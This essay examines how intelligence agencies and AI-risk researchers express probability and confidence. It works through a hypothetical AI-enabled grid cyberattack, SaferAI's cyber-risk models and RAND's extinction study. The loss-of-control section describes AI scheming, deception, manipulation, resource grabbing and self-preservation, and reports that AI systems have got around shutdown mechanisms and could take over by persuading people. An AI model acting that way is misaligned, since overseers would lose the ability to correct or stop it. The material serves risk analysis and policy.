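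In *CIA Support to Policymakers*, a study of the Iran estimate, Treverton (2013) draws the opposite conclusion from the same distinction between likelihood and confidence. He argues that because the two are different, analysts can state a probability explicitly even when they have low confidence in it. He cites a 1990 estimate on the crisis in the Soviet Union, in which analysts set out four scenarios for the coming year on one page and gave each a rough probability. His argument is strong against agencies that already report confidence separately, because they can use that rating to show that a number is uncertain. Experiments could test whether officials notice this caveat.

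The third argument is that people think in words. Dhami reviews research in which people generally preferred to express their own uncertainty verbally, especially when it came from lack of knowledge rather than chance. In one study, 119 CIA analysts listed the phrases they would use for probability and matched them to spinners with different proportions of red. The analysts listed eight phrases on average, close to the seven on the American and British scales, but together they used 170 different phrases. Only "likely" and "unlikely" were common, each listed by about 70 analysts. The study supports the idea that seven or eight levels come naturally, but an agency can't assume that its staff already share a vocabulary.

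Some of the reasons analysts give for preferring words don't serve the reader. Canadian analysts told a researcher that numbers were hard to work out and gave a false sense of precision. They also worried that managers would use numbers to score their performance, though a minister would presumably want to know those scores.

Analysts who prefer words to numbers may still dislike the official terms. In The Cipher Brief, a practitioner who has written and edited thousands of assessments reports that only a tiny percentage used the Directive 203 framework. He finds plain words such as "likely" more effective than percentages, and points out that a quick email or phone call to an official rarely leaves room for a seven-point scale. He writes that analysts are "quite unlikely" to use the standards, adding in brackets that he means less than 30%. His phrase is not on the American scale, which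 calls an estimate just under 30% "unlikely".

Fixed words help agencies agree on a judgment without first agreeing on a number, an advantage their defenders could emphasize more. Representatives of the American agencies go through each National Intelligence Estimate line by line. If three of them put the probability of the grid attack at 8%, 12% and 18%, they can all accept "very unlikely" and spend the meeting on the evidence. But the reader never learns that the highest estimate was more than twice the lowest. The bands can also create disagreement between analysts whose estimates are nearly the same, because 19% and 21% require different words.

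How much a decision-maker loses by getting a phrase instead of a number depends on the decision. A phrase is enough when every probability it covers leads to the same choice. The $300 million testing programme pays for itself only if the probability of the grid attack is above 12%. That threshold is inside the American range for "very unlikely", so an official who is given only that phrase cannot tell whether to approve the programme. If the programme cost $100 million, the threshold would fall to 4%, which is below the whole range, and the official could approve it on the phrase alone.

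Defenders can also point out that the average forecast lost little accuracy when Friedman, Baker and colleagues rounded it to the seven American ranges. But that result depends on readers knowing the ranges, and studies give reason to doubt that they do. Wark's survey, *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, published alongside Kent's article, found broad agreement on "probable" and much disagreement on other expressions. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*, found that readers kept closer to an official scale when they saw numbers, with or without the words.

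### AI warnings in undefined words

Much of what governments read about AI doesn't use any of these scales. For example, the International AI Safety Report 2026 describes every course that AI progress might take up to 2030 as "plausible", a word that is missing from all four columns of the table and works much like Kent's "possible". Kent would have accepted "plausible" as a way of saying that nobody could estimate the odds. But the report also includes numerical forecasts from experts, so people evidently can estimate them on some questions.

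The companies' phrase about biological weapons, "could not rule out", is more misleading. In both of its 2007 notes, the National Intelligence Council defined "we cannot rule out" to mean an unlikely or even remote event whose consequences are serious enough to mention. An official who learned to read intelligence estimates may therefore take the companies' phrase to mean that the odds are low, when the companies may have meant only that their tests were inconclusive.

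The American agencies' public reports can mix defined and undefined terms on the same page. Directive 203 applies to all their analytic products, including the 2026 Annual Threat Assessment, so a development in AI described there as "likely" has an official probability range of 55% to 80%, but "could" has no defined range. The 2007 notes used "might" and "may" when analysts could not assess the likelihood, and Kent treated "could" as a synonym of "possible". "Significant" has no range either, because it describes the size of an effect, not its probability. "AI could enable significant attacks on the power grid" would be true whether the chance were 0.5% or 60%, and whether the blackout lasted an hour or a month.

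An analyst who has a view of the odds can easily repair such a sentence by replacing "could" with "highly unlikely", and "significant" with "a million people without power for a day". If she has no view of the odds, she can say so. The British yardstick exists partly to discourage statements of the form "if X were to occur then Y might happen", which sound like judgements but are unclear.

Fixed scales are weakest for the most frightening AI risks. Experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's study put the chance of a catastrophe by 2050 at 1% if AI progress is slow and 5% if it is rapid. Both forecasts are a "remote chance" on the British yardstick and "highly unlikely" on NATO's scale, and both can be "almost no chance" on the American one, so the fivefold difference is lost. The experts' 0.3% forecast for 2030 is below the bottom of the American scale, which starts at 1%.

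A defender can reply that only the best forecasters can tell 1% from 5%, as the rounding test suggested. That may justify a single band, but it doesn't justify calling the band "almost no chance". Kent warned that even at 30%, a word like "improbable" would sound much more negative than the analyst intended, and he advised using a few more words for important events. Treverton complains more generally that analysts push grave possibilities to the margins of estimates because they judge them unlikely. An agency could split the bottom band, for example into below 0.1%, 0.1% to 1% and 1% to 5%, and give each part a neutral name, but it would then need analysts who could place an AI catastrophe in the right part.

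## The case for causal models and competing hypotheses

A government could know the exact probability of an AI catastrophe and still not know how to prevent it. In September 2026, AI researchers publicly acknowledged a non-zero chance that AI would kill humanity within the next decade. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reported the warning and then asked how AI would do it. A minister who accepts the warning needs an answer before spending any money, because a stockpile of vaccines helps against an engineered virus but not against a blackout.

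Advocates of causal models argue that a decision-maker needs to know which step a policy would change, which assumptions the conclusion rests on, and what would show it to be wrong. A probability alone, whether a number or a phrase, provides none of this. Many advocates also use numbers, but they assign them to separate steps, so an engineer who knows about control systems can dispute one estimate without disputing the whole forecast.

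### Four steps to a blackout

The grid attack has four steps. Each probability in the table assumes that the attackers have completed the steps before it.

| Step | Probability | A measure that acts on this step |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers obtain a capable AI model | 0.8 | Testing models before release |
| They enter a grid operator's network | 0.5 | Repairing software flaws faster |
| They reach its control systems | 0.5 | Separating control systems from office computers |
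| They cut power to a million people for a day | 0.6 | Keeping spare transformers |

0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.12

The overall risk is still 12%, but an official can now see which step each measure would affect. If testing halved the probability of the first step, from 0.8 to 0.4, the overall risk would fall to 6% and the expected loss would fall by $600 million, from $1.2 billion to $600 million.

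Halving any other step would save the same amount, because the overall risk is the product of all four. The best target is therefore the step that costs least to halve, which may not be the one where AI helps attackers most. If the operator could halve the third step for $50 million by separating its control systems from its office computers, the government should probably start there.

Reducing attackers' chance of success by a fixed amount saves more at steps where they are already more likely to fail. Lowering it from 0.8 to 0.7 at the first step saves $150 million, while lowering it from 0.5 to 0.4 at the second saves $240 million.

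The steps also make it easier to question a policy. To break even, the $300 million testing programme would have to lower the probability of the first step from 0.8 to 0.6, and an official can ask how it would do that. It would work only if developers withheld or safeguarded the models that failed and attackers had no substitute.

There are reasons to doubt both conditions. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, assume that attackers can get full use of a model's dangerous capabilities, either by getting around the safeguards of a closed model or by modifying an open-weight one, which anyone can download. If a good enough open-weight model is available abroad, the probability of the first step might stay close to 0.8 and the testing programme would save very little. But if spare transformers lowered the probability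 of the last step from 0.6 to 0.4, the risk would fall to 8% whichever model the attackers used.

### When a step is uncertain or two steps share a cause

Suppose the analysts think the third step's probability is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.8. The average is still 0.5 and the overall risk is still 12%, so a briefing that gave only the final number would not change. But the attack's probability is now either 4.8% or 19.2%, and trials on a replica control system could show which.

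The government can calculate what those trials are worth. A hypothetical $700 million package of defences that would halve the risk has an expected saving of $600 million, so without the trials the government should turn it down. After the trials, it would buy the package only if the risk turned out to be 19.2%, in which case the package would save $960 million, for a net gain of $260 million. That result has a 50% chance, so the trials are worth up to $130 million.

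Multiplying the probabilities of the steps gives the right answer only if each estimate assumes success at the step before. Analysts can easily get this wrong when two steps share a cause. Suppose half of the groups that attack the grid are experts, with a 90% chance of entering the network and then a 90% chance of reaching the control systems. The other half are amateurs, with a 10% chance at each step. Each step has an average probability of 50% across all the groups, and multiplying the averages gives 25%, but the correct figure is 41%.

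The 12% estimate for the risk of a blackout is much too low. Most of the groups that enter the network are experts, so 82% of those that get in go on to reach the control systems. This raises the chance of completing both steps to 41% and the risk of a blackout to 19.7%. AI could also be a shared cause, because an AI model that can find a way into the network may well be good at the next step too. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) suggests adding the shared cause to the risk model as a separate factor that influences both steps.

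A chain of steps can also leave out other routes to the same harm. If attackers had an independent 5% chance of causing the blackout through a supplier's software update, the total risk would be 1 − (0.88 × 0.95), or 16.4%. Separating the control systems from the office network might not affect this second route.

Breaking a route into smaller steps helps only up to a point. An expert estimating whether a state could break into a network can draw on everything she knows about past break-ins, but as Murray and colleagues note, a list of specific methods will miss some that attackers could use. Extra steps can also make a danger look smaller than it is. Ten steps that are each 80% likely have a combined probability of only 11%, so an analyst who wanted to play down a risk could keep adding steps that each sounded likely.

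### Modelling real cyberattacks

Both papers come from a project led by SaferAI, a research organisation. Its researchers object to how AI developers currently manage risk, which is to add safeguards when a model passes some threshold of dangerous capability. Developers who do this never measure the risk itself, so they can't say how much the safeguards reduce it. In aviation, by contrast, American regulators require that failures which would prevent a safe landing occur less than once in a billion flight hours.

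The project's basic formula for the expected annual loss from one kind of cyberattack is:

Expected loss = number of attackers × attempts per attacker each year × probability of success × damage per success

If two groups each attack the grid once a year, and each attack has a 2% chance of causing $10 billion of damage, the expected loss is $400 million a year, or $1.2 billion over three years. If AI led two more such groups to attack, the expected loss would double even though no attacker had become more skilled. Testing what AI models can do would not be enough to detect this increase.

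Murray and colleagues built nine models of this kind, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. In one, which is close to the grid example, a state-level team uses an undisclosed flaw in remote-access software to enter the network of a large American electricity company and gains access to the servers that manage distribution. The team copies the diagrams and settings of more than 1,000 substations. On a signal, its malware opens the circuit breakers at about 30 substations at once, and about a million customers lose power.

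They divided attacks into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of 14 tactics that hackers use, such as gaining initial access and moving between computers on a network. They left out tactics whose failure would not stop the attack. The attack succeeds only if all the remaining tactics do, and the probability for each tactic assumes that the previous one succeeded, as in the four-step example. If attackers can complete a tactic by either of two independent methods, A and B, the probability that they complete it is P(A) + P(B) − P(A)P(B).

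The team first estimated each factor for a world without useful AI, using incident data and past cases. In the methods paper, Murray and colleagues report testing one of the experts who reviewed these estimates. They gave him twelve probabilities, three of which they had deliberately falsified along with the reasoning, and he objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the test involved only one reviewer and three errors.

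They then estimated how much AI would change each factor, using two sets of hacking tasks: Cybench, with 40 puzzles in the style of hacking competitions, and BountyBench, with 40 real software vulnerabilities. They asked experts to imagine that a certain task was the hardest an AI model could reliably solve, and to estimate each factor for attackers who had that model. With answers for about five tasks of increasing difficulty, anyone can look up the estimated risk when a new model gets a better score.

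Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts the team approached agreed to take part. For every question, each expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay within that range. The experts then discussed their reasons in an online workshop run by superforecasters and gave a second set of estimates in private. One scenario required 50 of these answers from each expert, so the team did this only for ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized firms. For the other eight scenarios, including the attack on the grid, the team had the AI model Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five invented experts, and one human expert checked the results for implausible figures.

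The last stage is a *Monte Carlo simulation*, which repeats a calculation many times with different inputs to show the range of possible results. For each draw, the computer picks one expert at random and chooses a value for every factor from the range that expert thought plausible. It uses the same expert for every factor because someone who is pessimistic about one step may be pessimistic about the others. In the grid example, one draw might be 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.5, or 6.3%, and the next 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.8, or 25.2%. After thousands of draws, an analyst can report how often the risk exceeds, say, 20%.

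In seven of the nine scenarios, access to the best AI models of October 2025 raised the expected loss. In some scenarios this was mainly because AI brought in more attackers, and in others mainly because it made attacks more likely to succeed or more damaging. For the large grid attack, according to the simulated experts, those models could not yet give meaningful help with sophisticated exploits, but a model able to solve every task in the benchmark probably could. A government could therefore test each new model for this ability.

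The dollar figures are much less reliable. In the ransomware scenario, the only one assessed by both human and simulated experts, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average. But their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower, and the humans' estimate of the increase in total risk was in some cases more than ten times as large. In two scenarios AI appeared to reduce the risk, partly because the simulated experts gave narrower ranges than those for the world without AI. The human experts also made mistakes. One estimated that a factor would be three times lower with AI than without it, apparently because they had ignored the baseline.

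Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. They did not model how defenders would respond, or whether a developer's safeguards might keep attackers from using an AI model. But they think numbers are worth publishing because others can find the errors in them. If a risk model predicts ten times as much damage and losses don't rise, the risk model is probably wrong.

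### Heuer's test of rival explanations

An analyst can write a detailed chain of steps and still have the wrong explanation. Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, designed Analysis of Competing Hypotheses to make analysts compare their preferred explanation with its rivals. His book *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999) sets out the method in eight steps.

The analyst begins by listing the plausible hypotheses, preferably with colleagues who disagree. For the grid, there could be three explanations of what has so far prevented a major attack:

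- **Skill:** Attackers lack hacking skill, and better AI models will supply it.
- **Equipment:** Attackers lack knowledge of grid equipment, and AI models will add little.
- **Restraint:** Some states could already carry out the attack, but they fear retaliation.

The choice between hypotheses matters because each favours a different policy. If skill is the obstacle, testing AI models makes most sense. If equipment is the obstacle, the government should protect technical information and isolate the control systems. If states are holding back, deterrence and diplomacy may do more than either of these policies.

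The second step is to list the evidence, including assumptions and anything the analyst would expect to see but hasn't. In the third, she puts the hypotheses and evidence in a matrix and works across the rows, comparing one item with every hypothesis before moving to the next. If she worked down the columns instead, she could easily collect support for her favourite and stop. All the evidence in this matrix is invented:

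| Evidence | Skill | Equipment | Restraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminals use AI models to write phishing emails | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| No cyberattack has cut power to a million people for a day | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| In a test, novices with an AI model take over a replica control system | Fits | Conflicts | Fits |
| Intruders with the newest models enter office networks but get no further | Conflicts | Fits | Fits |
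| A foreign state's malware sits unused in several control systems | Conflicts | Conflicts | Fits |

The fourth step is to refine the hypotheses and remove evidence that doesn't help to choose between them. Heuer compared such evidence to a high temperature, which shows that a patient is ill but not which illness they have. The first two rows contain evidence of this kind. AI-written phishing emails, for example, are equally likely under all three hypotheses, even though news of them may alarm a minister and an analyst could find many examples.

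Probability theory shows why this evidence doesn't help the analyst choose between the three hypotheses. Suppose the analyst first gives each hypothesis a probability of one third, and the phishing emails have a 95% chance of appearing under each. Bayes' rule multiplies each starting probability by the chance of the evidence under that hypothesis, then rescales the results to add up to 100%. Multiplying all three by 0.95 leaves them equal, so each is still one third after rescaling.

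The test with novices can shift the probabilities of the three hypotheses more than any number of phishing emails could. Suppose novices have a 60% chance of succeeding if skill is the obstacle, 10% if equipment is, and 30% if states are holding back, since that last hypothesis implies little about novices. If the hypotheses start out equally likely, a success changes their probabilities to 60%, 10% and 30% respectively.

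In the fifth step, the analyst draws a tentative conclusion by trying to disprove each hypothesis. The analyst favours the one with the least evidence against it, even if another has more evidence for it. Here the skill and equipment hypotheses each conflict with two items of evidence, and the restraint hypothesis conflicts with none. An analyst who had looked only for evidence supporting the skill hypothesis would have found three items and might have stopped there.

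The sixth step is to ask what would happen if a crucial piece of evidence were wrong. Restraint depends heavily on the report of unused malware. If criminals had left the malware behind by accident, no row would favour restraint over both its rivals. Restraint would still fit the other evidence, but a hypothesis may do that because it is too vague to contradict, and here the fit would come mainly from the fact that a claim about what states want implies little about what hackers can do.

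Seventh, the analyst reports how likely all the hypotheses are, not just the leading one. Last, she lists future events that would change her mind. If a state at war tried to black out an enemy city and failed because it didn't understand the equipment, that would count against the restraint hypothesis and for the equipment one.

The restraint hypothesis resembles the grid scenario of Murray and colleagues, in which the attackers want an option they can use quickly in a future international crisis. They plan to do enough damage to shake public confidence but not enough to guarantee retaliation. If the hypothesis is right, a government that watched only the progress of AI models could miss the most important warning, a worsening dispute with the state whose malware is already in place.

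Heuer's method can't identify the true explanation if the analyst leaves it off the list, and whether the method improves people's judgement is a question for experiments. It is appealing because it makes analysts write down assumptions that would otherwise go untested, as some assumptions did in past intelligence failures.

### RAND's attempt to prove itself wrong

RAND, an American think tank, tried to disprove a hypothesis about human extinction in its May 2025 report *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. The lead author, the physical scientist Michael Vermeer, describes the work in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. Forecasters often put the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100 between 0% and 10%. Vermeer and his two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, doubted that such predictions were much use for policy.

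They hypothesized that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is "conclusively an extinction threat". They believed this because people are numerous, adaptable and spread across the planet, but one convincing scenario would refute it. They asked only whether AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try, and a catastrophe that left survivors did not count.

They started with nuclear war and concluded that some people would probably survive the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter even if AI launched all of the world's 12,000 or more warheads. There are too few warheads to irradiate all the usable farmland, and the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs.

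Pathogens came closer to refuting the hypothesis. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 survivors, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. A combination of engineered pathogens could probably kill almost everyone it infected, but AI would also have to reach the communities that had isolated themselves. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*, the report concluded that "we cannot rule out the possibility". This is no more precise than the nearly identical phrase AI companies use about biological weapons.

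The third scenario was deliberately heating the planet. Carbon dioxide would not be enough, but some industrial gases trap far more heat and stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred megatons of them, less by mass than annual plastic production, could make the whole Earth uninhabitable. The report calls this "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis", as quoted by The Sociable, but adds that AI's role in causing it is unclear.

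So the hypothesis narrowly survived, largely because the word "conclusively" sets a standard that few scenarios about future technology could meet. RAND also examined only three kinds of threat. One good scenario would have refuted the hypothesis, but finding none among those three does not prove that none exists. The report mentions that an attacker might combine methods, for example by using nuclear weapons on the survivors of a pandemic.

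The study is more useful for its account of what AI would need to cause human extinction. It would have to aim for extinction, control the physical systems that create the threat, persuade people to help while hiding its actions, and keep running without human maintainers. RAND concluded that it would fail if it lacked any one of these. A government can therefore look for each separately and obstruct whichever is easiest to obstruct. Some measures Vermeer recommends, such as restricting potent greenhouse gases and watching for pandemics, would help even if AI never became dangerous.

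Vermeer also argues against shutting down AI development, because people care a great deal about its likely benefits. This may be right, but it does not follow from the three scenarios, which contain no estimate of those benefits.

Critics replied that a system much more intelligent than people would not be limited to methods that three researchers had thought of. Their main objection was that AI could take over without killing everyone. The Netherlands surrendered in 1940 after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, roughly one in every 8,000 of the country's inhabitants. An AI system that gained control this way could cause extinction later, by any means and however slowly. It could also hire or persuade people to do the physical work that RAND thought would require capable robots.

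The Rotterdam comparison assumes a lot, because the German army had already invaded, whereas AI would first have to acquire comparable power. But the critics identified a step that RAND had largely skipped. RAND asked whether AI had the physical means to kill everyone, while the critics think the decisive moment comes earlier, when people can no longer stop AI. Two forecasters who gave only their risk estimates, 1% and 10%, might never have found out that they disagreed about this.

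### Warning signs of lost control

If the decisive moment is the loss of control, governments need to recognise it in advance. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), written for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, proposes a way to do this. It defines loss of control as a hypothetical state in which an AI system departs so far from its authorised limits that its operator can't prevent, contain or reverse the results.

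They borrow a method called indications and warning, which intelligence agencies use to watch for threats such as a surprise attack. An *indicator* is a behaviour that would, in theory, signal loss of control, and an *indication* is documented evidence that the behaviour has occurred. They chose seven indicators, drawing on four closed meetings with AI companies, researchers and policy experts, as well as interviews and two simulated crises. The right-hand column of the table adds a less alarming explanation for each indicator.

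| Indicator | Behaviour | A less alarming explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Scheming | Secretly pursues its own goals while appearing to obey | Researchers told the model to pursue a goal at any cost |
| Manipulation | Exploits vulnerable users, manipulates its operators or works with other AI systems to get around human control | Training for users' approval led to flattery |
| Deception | Systematically creates false beliefs | The model made factual errors |
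| Self-preservation | Avoids shutdown, correction or replacement | Shutdown would have interrupted its task |
| Unauthorised acquisition of resources | Obtains access, permissions or human help beyond its limits | The operator set the limits unclearly |
| Goal misgeneralisation | Competently pursues the wrong goal in a new situation | The instructions did not cover the situation |
| Drift | Becomes less aligned over time in use | Users began to give it different tasks |

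Tkeshelashvili and colleagues report that all seven have already appeared in experiments, academic research and real products. For example, AI systems have got around shutdown mechanisms to continue their tasks. This is worrying, but it fits two hypotheses equally well. The system may resist shutdown in general, or it may only be trying to finish its work.

A better test would distinguish self-preservation from an attempt to finish the task. Researchers could shut a model down after it had finished its task, or give it a task that it could complete only by shutting down. If the model resisted in either case, its resistance would be hard to explain as an attempt to finish the task, so it would be diagnostic evidence of self-preservation. An AI system that ran a power station and ignored shutdown commands would be dangerous whatever its reason, but its developer would need to know the reason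 in order to fix it.

The framework also has warning levels from 0 to 5. At level 1, indications appear only in research. Level 2 covers isolated incidents in real products, or several research findings that point to the same indicator. At level 3, the incidents form a consistent pattern across different products or uses. Level 4 includes widespread incidents, deliberate concealment and measurable harm. At level 5, the means of control have failed and corrections no longer work. By these definitions, the evidence from real products already rules out levels 0 and 1.

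A government could decide in advance what it would do at each level, which is much easier than agreeing on a response during a crisis. But words such as "isolated" and "widespread" have the same weakness as undefined probability words, because two officials could look at the same 50 incidents and choose different levels. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues also argue that even a 5% chance of the worst case should make loss of control a national security priority, but the levels have no probabilities, so an official can't tell which of them corresponds to 5%. Harm is already measurable at level 4, so a government that wanted to prevent it would have to act by level 3, when it might have evidence of a pattern of incidents but not of damage.

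## Do readers understand the probability the analyst meant?

An analyst who puts the grid attack at 12% and calls it "very unlikely" has used the American scale correctly, but the warning has failed if the official who reads it thinks of 2% or 40%. Researchers have tested for such misunderstandings since at least the 1960s, mostly by showing people a sentence containing a probability word and asking what number the writer had in mind.

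### From NATO officers to climate reports

*Handbook for Decision Analysis* (Barclay, Brown and colleagues, 1977), a manual sponsored by the Pentagon's research agency, describes an early test with 23 NATO officers who were used to reading intelligence reports. The officers read sentences that differed only in the probability phrase, such as "highly unlikely", and wrote down the percentage they would attach to each. They broadly agreed about "better than even" but disagreed widely about the other phrases.

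Richards Heuer reproduced these results in *Biases in Estimating Probabilities*, a chapter of his book on intelligence analysis, and added another example. An analyst had written that a ceasefire "is holding but could be broken within a week". When a researcher asked him for a number, he put the chance of a break at about 30%. A colleague who had helped to write the article put it at about 80%. They had thought they agreed, as had the board that approved Kent's "serious possibility".

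Heuer believed that readers interpret vague words to fit what they already think. Suppose an ambassador in Cairo reads that there is "little chance" of an attack on the embassy. If he already thought the chance was one in a hundred, he will do very little, and if he thought it was one in four, he may do a lot. The report is consistent with both views, so it changes neither. Heuer recommended putting a number in brackets after the phrase.

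David Budescu and colleagues later tested this remedy on reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research for governments. On the IPCC's own scale, "likely" means more than 66% and "very likely" more than 90%. In a 2009 experiment, one group read sentences from the reports with no help, another could consult the scale, and a third had the percentages printed in each sentence. The third group's interpretations came closest to the official meanings, according to the summary by Mandel and Irwin.

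*Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) gives the later results. In 2012, Budescu's readers gave a best guess inside the official range for 21% of sentences with no help, 19% with access to the scale and 30% with printed percentages. On average, they put "unlikely" at 44% and "likely" at 54%, only ten points apart. In 2014, the team repeated the test in 24 countries and 17 languages. Agreement was 27% with access to the scale and 40% with printed percentages, so printing the percentages also helped outside English. Readers opened the link to the scale only about one time in eight.

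Part of the problem was the IPCC's scale, whose ranges overlap. "Likely" officially covers 66% to 100%, including probabilities that most people would call "very likely". The American intelligence scale's ranges don't overlap, so it is a fairer test of whether readers understand the probability the analyst meant.

### A reference table against a printed range

Wintle and colleagues recruited 924 members of the public, just over half of them Australian, and showed them eight sentences from real American intelligence reports. One predicted that the situation in Afghanistan would "very likely" continue to deteriorate. Each of four phrases ("very unlikely", "unlikely", "likely" and "very likely") appeared twice. Participants gave their lowest, best and highest estimates of the probability the writers had in mind.

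The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. The first saw only the words. The second could click on a link to the official table, and the third could see a phrase's range by hovering over it. The fourth had the range printed in the sentence, as in "very unlikely (05–20%)".

To measure agreement, Wintle and colleagues compared each participant's range with the official one:

Overlap = length shared by the two ranges ÷ total length from the lowest end to the highest

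Suppose a reader takes "very unlikely" to mean 1% to 15%. Her range and the official range of 5% to 20% share 10 percentage points and together cover 19, so the overlap is 53%. If she had answered 30% to 50%, the two ranges would be 10 points apart and span 45 points in total, so her score would be −22%.

Under this measure, a reader who answers 10% to 15% scores only 33%, even though her range is entirely within the official one and gives her a better idea of the analyst's 12% than the table could. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes*, therefore reanalysed the data using the share of each reader's range that fell inside the official one, which gives this reader 100%.

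| What participants saw | Overlap, original measure | Overlap, revised measure | Best guesses inside the official range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word only | 32% | 51% | 59% |
| Word, with a link to the table | 39% | 60% | 64% |
| Word, with the range on mouse-over | 40% | 60% | 65% |
| Word, with the range printed beside it | 66% | 82% | 82% |

The choice of measure affects how poorly words perform, but not which format performs best. The table helped little, mainly because people rarely used it. Only 47% of those with the link clicked on it, and those who did clicked for an average of two of the eight sentences. Low use doesn't fully explain the result, because even the people who clicked reached an overlap of only 44% on the original measure.

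The result for printed ranges is less impressive than it looks, because readers were asked what the writers meant by a phrase and the answer was printed right beside it. More surprisingly, 18% of the best guesses still fell outside the range. People seem to find it hard to drop their own meaning of a familiar word, even when they can see the official one.

Readers also disagreed more about what the words for improbable events meant. The standard deviation of their best guesses was about 21 percentage points for "unlikely" and "very unlikely", and 13 for "likely" and "very likely". Most warnings about AI catastrophe use words from the low end of the scale.

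Another remedy is to keep the words but change the probability ranges they stand for. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2015), in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, built scales from the way people use probability words, and found that readers understood these better than the official ones. An agency could do the same for the officials it serves. However, Wintle and colleagues point out that averaging many people's readings of a phrase such as "almost no chance" moves the result towards the middle of the scale. A scale based on ordinary usage may therefore have no word for a probability as small as 0.3%, the experts' forecast for an AI catastrophe by 2030.

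### Does the word add anything to the number?

If readers do best with a range beside the word, an agency might ask whether it needs the word at all. Mandel and Irwin tested this with NATO's scale and 1,202 people from an online panel in Canada and the United States. Participants saw the scale and then read an analyst's forecast about 1,000 displaced civilians in danger. The analyst judged how likely it was that half of them would survive or, in another version, that half would die. Some participants saw this probability only as a word ("unlikely" or "likely"), some saw the word with NATO's range (10% to 40% or 60% to 90%), and some saw only the range. They then estimated the probability the analyst had in mind.

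Mandel and Irwin measured agreement in three ways: whether the reader's best guess was inside NATO's range, how far it was from the middle of that range, and how much of the reader's own range NATO's range covered. They also counted answers within one percentage point of 50%.

| Format | Best guesses inside NATO's range | Average distance from its midpoint | Share of reader's range inside NATO's | Best guesses of 49–51% |
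|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word only | 40% | 20.6 points | 40% | 37% |
| Word and range | 69% | 14.1 points | 72% | 9% |
| Range only | 69% | 15.0 points | 75% | 6% |

Readers who saw only a word did much worse on every measure. Their median guess was close to 50% for both "unlikely" and "likely", even though they had just seen NATO's scale. Adding the word to the range did not significantly change any of the three measures of agreement.

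One reason for this is that the word adds no information about the probability. In "unlikely (10% to 40%)", the word can only repeat the range or pull the reader towards a different figure. Mandel and Irwin describe an earlier study in which people overestimated the risks of a cancer treatment's side effects much more when they read "common" together with "up to 1 in 10" than when they read the number alone.

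Some of the answers near 50% may not have been estimates, because people often say "fifty-fifty" when they mean that they don't know. In the group that saw only words, 11% answered about 50% and gave the same figure for the lowest and highest possible values, compared with 0.3% in each of the other groups. Mandel and Irwin suspect that these people could not turn the probability word into a number. The forecast was about "half" of the civilians, which may also have prompted answers of 50%, but the people who read ranges saw "half" too and few of them answered 50%.

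Some official scales have no numbers. For example, the US Department of Homeland Security has graded terrorist threats as "elevated", "intermediate" or "imminent" without saying what probability each grade means (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017). Mandel and Irwin gave half of their word-only group a copy of NATO's scale with the percentages removed. Those who saw the full scale had slightly better overlap, 40% against 33%, but their best guesses were not significantly closer to the official meaning. Putting numbers in a reference table therefore helped readers far less than putting them in the sentence.

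Printing the official range has another drawback. An analyst who puts the chance of the grid attack at 10% to 14% would have to write "very unlikely (5–20%)". The official might think she could not rule out 20%, when the printed range only defines the phrase. If the agency dropped the phrase, she could write "10% to 14%", and the range would show her own uncertainty. Mandel and Irwin recommend this, though they accept that a fixed scale is better than no scale where analysts care more about ease than clarity.

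In *Arithmetic computation with probability words and numbers*, by Mandel, Tran and colleagues, people calculated with probabilities more accurately when they had single numbers than when they had words. Ranges were no better than words. The grid example shows why this matters for causal models. If an analyst described its four steps as likely, roughly even, roughly even and likely, multiplying the ends of the American ranges for these words would give anything from 6% to 19%. Multiplying 0.8, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6 gives 12%.

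### Likelihood confused with confidence

A reader who understood the difference between likelihood and analytic confidence would treat "12%, low confidence" as a vaguer claim than "12%, high confidence". For example, she might think the first analyst could reasonably have said anything from 3% to 30%, and the second anything from 10% to 15%. She would not take low confidence alone to mean that an attack was less likely.

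Readers confuse the likelihood of an event with the analyst's confidence in that judgment. *Communicating uncertainty in national security intelligence* (Irwin and Mandel, 2022) reports two experiments, one with 481 people, including 41 intelligence analysts, and one with 624. Changing the stated confidence level moved people's estimates up or down the scale more than it widened or narrowed them. The analysts made the same mistake as the public, although keeping likelihood and confidence apart is part of their job.

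The analysts did better at interpreting "likely" and "unlikely", but not perfectly. Irwin and Mandel asked people for their best estimates and their upper and lower limits at different points, with other tasks in between. About a quarter of the analysts and more than half of the public gave inconsistent answers, such as a best estimate outside their own limits. The study had only 41 analysts, so a quarter is about ten people and the exact share is uncertain.

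Most of the public preferred numbers, while the analysts were about equally divided between words and numbers. But most people in both groups thought numbers were more informative, so some analysts prefer words even though they consider them less informative, perhaps because words are easier to write.

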